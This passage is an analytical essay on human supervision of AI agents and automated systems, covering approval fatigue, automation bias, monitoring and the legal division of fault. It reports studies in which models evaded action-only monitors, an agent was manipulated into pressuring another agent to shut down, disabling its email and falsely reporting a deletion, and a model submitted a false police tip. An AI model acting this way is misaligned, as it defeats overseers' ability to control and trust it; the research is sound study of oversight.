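The largest recent experiment comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands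 early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session was.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in a poor human result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose database was at stake might read more carefully, and 13.6 percent is probably too low an estimate for a nurse or a trader. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

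Figures from real use are less clear. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, which is more telling. People apparently do read a request when they have an opinion about it, but someone can reject a plan over taste and still miss a dangerous command.

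Many users stop reviewing some or all commands. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experienced users seem to supervise more by watching and interrupting than by approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent, according to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. This could be a sensible way to supervise, since a person who isn't clicking through requests has more attention for the work as a whole. But the study didn't establish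 whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a formative study of 12 people that users could describe overseeing an AI less closely but might not notice it while it was happening. An employer therefore can't rely on supervisors to say when they have stopped paying attention. The paper's main experiment, with 36 people, distinguishes agents that visibly fail from agents whose work is flawed but looks finished. A crash or an error message prompts the user to check the work, but a neat report with a wrong total doesn't.

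### Trusting the machine's answer

A supervisor who is paying attention may still defer to the system. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

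Experienced supervisors catch more of an AI system's errors, but even they can miss more than half. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent.

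Htin cites *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), an older experiment with a robot guide in a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it guide them badly. With smoke and alarms around them, they had little time to think, so this is better evidence about emergencies than about a reviewer at a desk.

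### Losing attention and taking back control

Psychologists have known about fading attention since the Second World War, when the British armed forces wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had 25 servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, although the task became no harder (*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, 1948). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

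Even trained professionals whose own lives are at risk can fail to notice a problem in time. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed off Indonesia in January 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not notice what the engine instruments showed. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they couldn't recover from the dive.

A supervisor also needs time to take back control, even after a clear signal. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take over from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

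Some drivers need much longer than average to take over from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when there was no emergency (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The quickest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26. A car that allowed everyone the average time would leave some people unready.

A driver can have a hand on the wheel without being in control of the car. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from the automated system. The safety driver in Tempe looked up about one second before the crash.

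None of these times applies directly to software. A driver who looks up sees the road and knows roughly what to do, but someone called to an agent that has been working for an hour must first find out what it has done. The paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's choices and foresee their consequences, all at the same time. Users often cannot keep up with all of this.

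### Six hundred requests in one shift

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor must approve or stop each action a company's agents request. During an eight-hour shift, 600 requests arrive, which leaves 48 seconds for each one without breaks. Six of the requests are harmful. The supervisor catches 70 percent of these and wrongly stops 5 percent of the other 594.

6 × 0.70 = 4.2 correct stops

594 × 0.05 = 29.7 wrong stops

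The supervisor stops about 34 requests, and only about 4 of those stops are right. The other 30 or so hold up a colleague's work unnecessarily, even though the supervisor is performing well by most standards and far better than Anthropic's testers did.

After a few weeks of this, the supervisor will reasonably start to doubt their sense that something is wrong. Colleagues complain about the delays, and nobody thanks the supervisor for preventing harm. The natural response is to stop only the requests that look worst. Suppose the supervisor now wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless requests but catches only 40 percent of harmful ones. The table compares this with the original shift, and with one in which the company has first filtered out 540 harmless requests.

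| | Original shift | Supervisor grows reluctant to stop | Company filters requests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 600 | 600 | 60 |
| Time for each | 48 seconds | 48 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Correct stops | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Wrong stops | 29.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Share of stops that are right | 12% | 29% | 61% |
| Harmful requests approved | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The reluctant supervisor lets through twice as many harmful actions, but would look better to a manager who counted only false alarms, because the share of stops that are correct more than doubles.

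Experiments on visual search have found this kind of shift. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, which is also the proportion of harmful requests in the example. So the example's 70 percent catch rate may be about the best an employer can expect from people looking for something so rare.

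### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that overseers will catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that the policies therefore give little protection and may do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily if it promises that a human will check each decision, and when a decision goes wrong, it is easy to blame the front-line worker who approved it.

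Before the agency adopts the algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Others accept most of the evidence but think better design can make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that overseers need the power to change what happens, suitable access to information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. An employer can provide or encourage most of these. Htin would make deployers design the job around human abilities, and also wants courts to distinguish useful overseers from "warm body" ones, who have no real influence.

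One of Htin's suggestions is deliberate friction. A judge might have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score, so that the score can't anchor the judge's thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested similar measures with 199 people, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These measures reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers more than explaining its reasoning did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and an employer in a hurry may be tempted to remove them.

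Both Green and Htin want evidence that the overseer can do the job, but they disagree about what should happen without it. Green would keep the system out of use, while Htin would let the deployer go ahead and pay compensation if its careless design led to harm. Green's rule seems better for decisions like taking a child into care, which compensation can't undo, and Htin's for a tool that sorts invoices. Green's evidence is about people judging an algorithm's advice, which is much harder than seeing that a warehouse robot is pushing against a trapped colleague. A person with a stop button may oversee the robot well.

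### What helps supervisors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be more dangerous than one that sends five, although most people would expect it to be safer. Every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest number of requests is lower than the number of actions the system takes. An attacker could also hide a harmful request from a tired reviewer by sending many others with it.

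The difficulty is choosing which requests to leave out. If the company's filter in the example wrongly let through one of the six harmful requests, the supervisor would have to catch 84 percent of the remaining five, instead of 70 percent of all six, to prevent as much harm as before. With eight minutes per request, the supervisor might manage that. Anthropic's automated check let through 17 percent of the harmful actions in an earlier test on 52 real cases, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

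**Clearer requests.** According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. It can also require new approval for a suspicious command, even if the user has already allowed a similar one. These features are sensible, but IMDA gives no figures on whether they help people catch more errors. An explanation also helps only if it is true, and IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

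**Training on known failures.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008). Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Htin would require such training, and notes that American railway regulations already require staff to learn the limits of automated train control. The experiment was small and its participants weren't professionals, and training on past failures may not prepare people for new kinds of failure.

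**Planted test cases.** Many airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. A company could likewise plant harmful requests among an agent's real ones, provided that approving them had no effect. Without planted cases, the company cannot learn how many harmful requests its supervisors miss, because a missed one looks like a correct approval until something goes wrong. Planted cases may also keep supervisors alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback on each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards. This is the best supported of the measures here, although the evidence comes from people searching pictures rather than reading an agent's commands.

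**Workload limits.** Mackworth found that performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation rules apply the same idea to people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray, who should normally not review images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least 10. The supervisor in the example answers the fiftieth request after 40 minutes, roughly the point by which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing danger. Nobody has established the right limit for reviewing agents' work, and it probably differs between reading shell commands and reading medical notes.

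There is little direct evidence on protecting supervisors who stop the system wrongly, but the arithmetic strongly supports it. A good supervisor in the example makes about 30 wrong stops per shift. If the employer questions each one, the supervisor will soon stop almost nothing. Protection should cover honest mistakes, but not someone who stops everything to avoid reading it.

IMDA also suggests measuring how well supervisors are doing. A reviewer who rejects or changes very few of an agent's actions, or who answers very quickly, may be approving without reading. Employers can also look for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A low override rate might mean that the agent is good, and a fast answer might come from an expert. Supervisors who know about the targets can also game them by rejecting a few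 requests at random or waiting 20 seconds before clicking. The figures are much more useful alongside planted cases, which can show whether a reviewer who answers in three seconds is still catching bad requests.

### Harm that nobody can see on the screen

Even an attentive supervisor can't notice a problem without some visible sign of it. As AI agents do more than people can review, companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. A human supervisor then sees mainly what the monitor reports.

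These monitors may be getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at keeping particular things out of what they write when researchers tell them to. When told to break out of weakly protected test environments, they also evaded detection by a monitor that saw only their actions, and did so more often than earlier models. Researchers instructed the models to misbehave or conceal something in these tests, so the results don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour would take long reasoning or be hard to hide. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI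 Monitorability*, that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

This makes a supervisor's screen with no warnings weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and it makes blame harder to assign. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. One reason is that an investigator can't say what a supervisor should have noticed if the record doesn't show what the system was doing.

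People can take months to find out what an agent did even when it hides nothing. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic didn't discover this for more than two months (Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and no detective had received it.

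The harm was slight, but with a more believable tip, detectives might have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person. A stop control would have made no difference, because the model had submitted the form long before anyone knew. Requiring approval before the model submitted anything to a real website would have worked much better. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour found, so the tip wasn't an isolated case.

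The scale of Anthropic's records helps explain why an agent's break-in in January 2026 came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A person spending 48 seconds on each would have needed about 15,000 eight-hour shifts. It would make no sense to blame an employee for not having read them, but it is fair to ask why the company let its models act on live websites with nobody in a position to notice a break-in.

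### When a failure to stop is a fault

Knowledge of the danger and time to act were two of the four conditions for blaming a supervisor. The research makes it possible to say more exactly what they require. Before a failure to stop counts as the supervisor's fault, the supervisor should have had:

- a sign of danger that a competent person could recognise, from a source other than the agent's own account of its work
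- enough time to understand the sign and act on it, judged by how long ordinary staff take in realistic drills
- the expertise to judge this kind of action, and training on the ways this system was known to fail
- a workload at which the employer had shown, for instance with planted cases, that people still notice problems
- freedom to stop the system without punishment for an honest mistake

Hindsight makes it difficult to judge whether a supervisor could have noticed the problem. After an accident, an investigator reads one harmful request out of 600 already knowing that it caused harm, so the danger seems obvious. Htin warns that courts may infer carelessness from the harm in this way. An employer or a court could guard against this by mixing the request in with ordinary ones and giving them to other trained reviewers at the original pace. If most of them also approve it, the supervisor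 did as well as could be expected under those conditions.

By this standard, a supervisor who misses a well-disguised payment at the 580th request of the shift isn't at fault, and the employer has to explain why it asked one person to review 600. A supervisor who set up a script to approve everything is at fault for abandoning the job, though this may not have caused the loss, since a careful reviewer might have missed the same payment. Fault is clearest when a supervisor receives an alarm that identifies which account is wrong, has practised the response and has ten minutes to act, but goes back to watching a film.

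## Whether fault can be traced and divided among developer, deployer and operator

Even a supervisor who ignores a clear alarm is rarely the only person who could have prevented the harm. Others built the system, supplied its parts and deployed it. Before a court can divide the loss among them, it has to find out what each one did and whether that contributed to the harm.

### Why the cause is hard to trace

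Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI agent to direct its robots. One night the robots drive into the shelves and destroy a customer's medical scanners, worth $1 million. The warehouse company bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on one company's language model, runs it on another's platform and connects it to the stock database with a tool from a third. Singapore's IMDA describes a similar supply chain for agents, which runs from model developers through platform, tool and application providers to deployers and end users.

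Each company knows only its own part of the system. The model's developer may have the requests it received and the replies it sent, but it doesn't know what was actually on the shelves. The tool supplier knows which stock records the agent looked up but not why. The software firm wrote the agent's instructions but doesn't know what was in the model's training data. IMDA warns that deployers can struggle to find out what information a supplier's agent relies on and what it infers from conversations. It describes how MSD, a drug company, confines suppliers' agents to their own platforms by default because they may not have been fully tested across several. This should also make faults easier to trace, since a fault that stays inside one platform points to one supplier.

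*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) traces a model's behaviour to the many people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the limits for its tests. A flaw in any of their work can reach every customer at once. This description is fair, but it gives a court little help, because someone who ranked answers two years ago could hardly have foreseen a collision in a warehouse. Singhal's practical suggestion, that incident reports should record who decided as well as what the model did, is more useful.

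The investigator may also be unable to reproduce the fault. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Agents built on the same model can also act differently because their instructions and past conversations differ. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two such agents that received the same request to move a file, which one refused and the other carried out.

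The system may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The software firm may correct its code the morning after the incident, which protects other customers but destroys evidence unless the firm keeps the old version. Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions and memory. At PwC's Singapore office, the team that built the report-drafting agents watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates through a formal process. A team like that could tell an investigator which version was running when the harm occurred.

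### The "but for" test

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what a party did or failed to do. If not, the party's conduct was a cause.

In the warehouse, suppose the software firm released a faulty update, the warehouse company switched off the robots' speed limit, and the supervisor ignored an alarm for five minutes. Avoiding any one of these failures would have saved the scanners. All three parties therefore caused the loss, and none can escape responsibility by pointing out that another could have prevented it. But this test of causation doesn't help divide the loss, because its result is the same for a small mistake as for a reckless one.

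The "but for" test can also clear everyone. Suppose the supervisor ignored the alarm and the stop button had a severed cable. Pressing the button alone would not have stopped the system, and neither would repairing the cable alone, because nobody pressed the button. Neither failure was therefore a "but for" cause, although the scanners would have survived if both people had done their jobs. Fischer and Ravizza's account of control has the same difficulty, because whoever neglected the cable could claim the same excuse as the supervisor.

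American courts faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They generally treat both fires as causes. It is less settled whether the same rule should apply to two failures to act, but it seems wrong for each careless party to escape responsibility because the other was also careless.

With an AI agent, we may not know what would have happened otherwise. But if the software firm kept both versions of the software and a record of the inputs, an investigator could replay the night many times in a simulation. The robots might, for example, hit the shelves in 40 of 100 replays with the update and in 2 of 100 without it.

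(40 − 2) ÷ 40 = 95%

On these figures, about 95 percent of the collisions with the update would not have happened without it. A civil court normally asks only whether something is more likely than not, so it could find that the update caused the loss. If the robots had hit the shelves in 30 replays without the update, the figure would be 25 percent. The claim would then probably fail, even though the update had made the robots more dangerous. (The calculation assumes that the update didn't also prevent some collisions that the old version would have caused.)

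### Agents that trigger one another's actions

Fault is harder to trace when one agent's output is another agent's instruction. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Each agent had its own isolated computer, used email and the chat service Discord, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Each also had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty AI researchers, most of whom did not own the agent they were dealing with, tried to make the agents misbehave.

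One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked, and Flux set up a task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The cost was small, but it could be large if the agents were ordering goods from each other for two companies. Either company could end the exchange by stopping its own agent, so under the "but for" test both would have caused the loss. Yet each company's supervisor might see only an agent answering messages, as it was supposed to.

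The researchers designed this experiment after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The owner's stop control worked, but the owner had misunderstood the cause.

In another case, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned. It then shared the document's link with another agent without being told to. If that agent had caused harm by following those rules, its owner might never have heard of the person who wrote them.

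Shapira and colleagues discuss who was at fault when Ash disabled its own email to protect a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. They consider five candidates:

- the person who asked for it
- the agent
- the owner, who had not set up access controls
- OpenClaw's developers, who gave the agent unrestricted access to its computer
- the model's developer, whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure

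The owner didn't ask for this or know about it, and lost the use of the agent's email as a result. But the owner had left the agent open to requests from other people. The paper doesn't decide who was responsible, and concludes that under current designs responsibility can't be clearly attributed or enforced.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the agents had few restrictions and experts were trying to break them. The researchers could say who had started each incident because they had the conversations, but they still couldn't settle how to share the blame. Companies in a real dispute might not even agree on what happened.

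### Records that make tracing possible

An investigator first needs to know which agent acted and for whom. IMDA advises recording the person or department behind each agent, whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and who delegated which powers to it. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA accepts that existing identity systems handle this badly when an agent works for several people or creates agents of its own.

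The people who give an agent orders need reliable identities too. One of Shapira's colleagues changed a Discord display name to match the name of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name and, on request, deleted its memory files, including its records of dealings with people.

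An agent should not be able to change the log of its own actions, and an investigator cannot rely on the agent's reports. One agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but its owner found the email still in the online mailbox.

A useful log contains the time, the agent's identity, the model version, the instructions and inputs the agent received, each tool it used and the result. For an approval, the log also needs the approver's name and what they saw on the screen. Without a record of the screen, nobody can tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received one. IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for logs of tool use and access. If a supplier can't provide them, the organisation should consider another supplier or give the agent a narrower job.

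Before anything goes wrong, the companies should also agree on a responsibility map, which lists who is answerable for each decision and who can halt what. For the warehouse, it might look like this:

| Decision or task | Who is answerable | Who can halt or reverse it | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an update | Software firm's release manager | Software firm, by restoring the old version | Test results, version and time of release |
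| Setting the speed limit | Warehouse operations director | Shift manager | Every change, with a name and a reason |
| Connecting a new tool | Warehouse IT manager | IT manager, by withdrawing access | Permissions granted and removed |
| Answering alarms | Supervisor on duty | Supervisor, with the stop button | Alarm and response times, latest test of the button |

The map should distinguish deciding from advising. At PwC, for instance, a risk team advises the use case owner on controls. A record that the owner rejected the team's advice would matter a great deal after an accident.

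A responsibility map that names only "the supervisor" won't show who was on duty at 3:12 a.m. or whether that person's access worked. The company needs a separate record for each shift of who could stop which systems, and when. The alarm log and the staff log must also use synchronized clocks, because a five-minute difference could make the wrong person look careless. Since the company decides what the map says, it could make its most junior employee answerable for everything. A court should therefore treat the map as evidence of what people agreed to do, then check whether they had the authority and means to do it.

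### The jury's split in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Once a court knows what each party did, it can apportion fault. In the recent case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, which made his car.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. Its limit on that road was 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, and about a minute before the crash the dashboard warned that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

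The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against both the driver, McGee, and Tesla. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he knew he had to watch for stop signs himself. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and switching Autopilot on again.

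Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane county road. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes.

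Tesla's role in causing the crash was less clear than McGee's. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. An expert for the victims conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot too, since drivers drop phones in ordinary cars. But Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide. She did not think McGee's admitted carelessness automatically made him solely responsible, particularly because he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

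At trial, the victims' side argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. McGee had already settled with them.

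The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, almost twice the victims' total loss, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In an earlier motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Business groups support the company in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the three features were not standard in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying its test car's braking in Tempe. These risks are real, but they are a weaker argument against a camera or against blocking the system on unsuitable roads.

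Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive award would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to the compensatory damages. The case was still pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) was last updated in July, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

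The 67 to 33 split was the jury's judgment, and another jury might have chosen quite different figures. It was still more precise than the result of the criminal case in Tempe, where the court could not assign a share of the blame to Uber.

### When one party cannot pay

Assigning a party a percentage of fault compensates the victim only if that party can pay. In the example of the $1 million of scanners, a court assigns 40 percent of the fault to the software firm that developed the agent, 45 percent to the warehouse company that deployed it and 15 percent to the supervisor. The supervisor is insured. Because the supervisor is also self-employed, the warehouse company isn't vicariously liable for the supervisor's share. The warehouse company then becomes insolvent and can't pay any of its $450,000.

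Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The customer gets $400,000 from the developer and $150,000 from the supervisor, a total of $550,000. Florida applies this rule to most claims of this kind, so Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's 67 percent share.

Under joint and several liability, the customer can demand the whole $1 million from any liable party. The developer is the obvious choice because it has the most money. It can then recover $150,000 from the supervisor, but it can't recover the insolvent deployer's $450,000. Another approach divides that $450,000 between the developer and the supervisor in proportion to their fault, which is 40 to 15.

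| Rule, with the deployer insolvent | Developer finally pays | Supervisor finally pays | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $400,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 |
| Developer pays everything, then claims the supervisor's share | $850,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Solvent parties divide the missing share | $727,273 | $272,727 | $1,000,000 |

The rules differ over who should bear the risk that a party can't pay. If each party owes only its own share, the risk falls on the customer, who did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay 85 percent of the loss for 40 percent of the fault. This seems harsh, but the developer chose to do business with the warehouse company and could have insisted that it carry insurance. The EU's new product liability rules likewise let an injured person recover the full loss from the developer. Some American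 states compromise by making a party pay other parties' shares only if its own fault passes a threshold, often 50 percent. Under a 50 percent threshold, the developer here would owe $400,000.

Joint and several liability is riskiest for the supervisor. If the developer had also gone out of business, the customer could demand the whole $1 million from the supervisor, who has 15 percent of the fault. An uninsured supervisor probably could not pay even $150,000. The customer would then recover $400,000 under the rule that each party pays only its own share.

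### How contracts move the loss

The companies may have agreed in advance to divide the loss differently, most importantly through indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other.

Suppose the warehouse company is solvent after all and pays the customer the whole $1 million. Without a contract, it could recover $400,000 from the developer and $150,000 from the supervisor, and would bear only its own $450,000 share. But the software contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $50,000.

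$1,000,000 − $50,000 − $150,000 = $800,000

The cap shifts $350,000 of the loss from the developer to the deployer, the warehouse company, which now bears 80 percent of the loss for 45 percent of the fault. The cap also leaves the developer with less reason to test its updates, unless it fears losing customers or facing a direct claim from the scanners' owner.

An indemnity can instead shift the loss to the developer. If the developer had promised to cover all claims arising from its updates, with no cap, the warehouse company might recover everything it had paid. The wording would matter, because the developer would argue that the claim arose partly from the disabled speed limit and the ignored alarm. The responsibility map and the logs would then be important evidence in the dispute between the two companies, even though the customer already had its money.

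An indemnity protects a developer only as far as the party that gave it can pay. If the warehouse company had promised to cover the developer's losses and then become insolvent, the developer would still bear $850,000 under joint and several liability. Insurance is more reliable if the policy covers harm done by AI and has a high enough limit. A developer that wants protection from a customer's mistakes should therefore ask for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity. A self-employed supervisor has even more reason to ask, since one night's work could lead to a claim for more than the supervisor will ever earn.

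## Whether blaming the supervisor is fair and makes systems safer

A supervisor who could owe more than they will ever earn has a strong reason to be careful, but may end up paying for other people's decisions. Critics think this happens often, and that blaming supervisors also leaves dangerous systems unfixed.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who run automated systems can absorb the blame for an accident even though they had little control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

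One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed the accident on "human error", meaning error by the operators.

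In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and one of the pilots raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The stall warning also misled the pilots, because it stopped when the nose was dangerously high and sounded again whenever they began to lower it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

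The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish objects that they kept nearly all the responsibility after designers and managers had taken over much of the control. American rules make a pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot can't cope in that time, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that failed.

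A company can therefore benefit from blame falling on the supervisor, even if it appointed one because it sincerely wanted a safeguard. If the software met its specification in an accident but the supervisor missed something, the company will face less pressure to change the software. Soon after the crash in Tempe, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

Elish does not think operators become moral crumple zones after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its technicians largely escaped blame because the machine had wrongly indicated that it had delivered no dose. Investigators also had months to trace the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known. A handful of chosen cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, but the Therac-25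 case suggests that slow investigations make them less likely.

### When a supervisor deserves the blame

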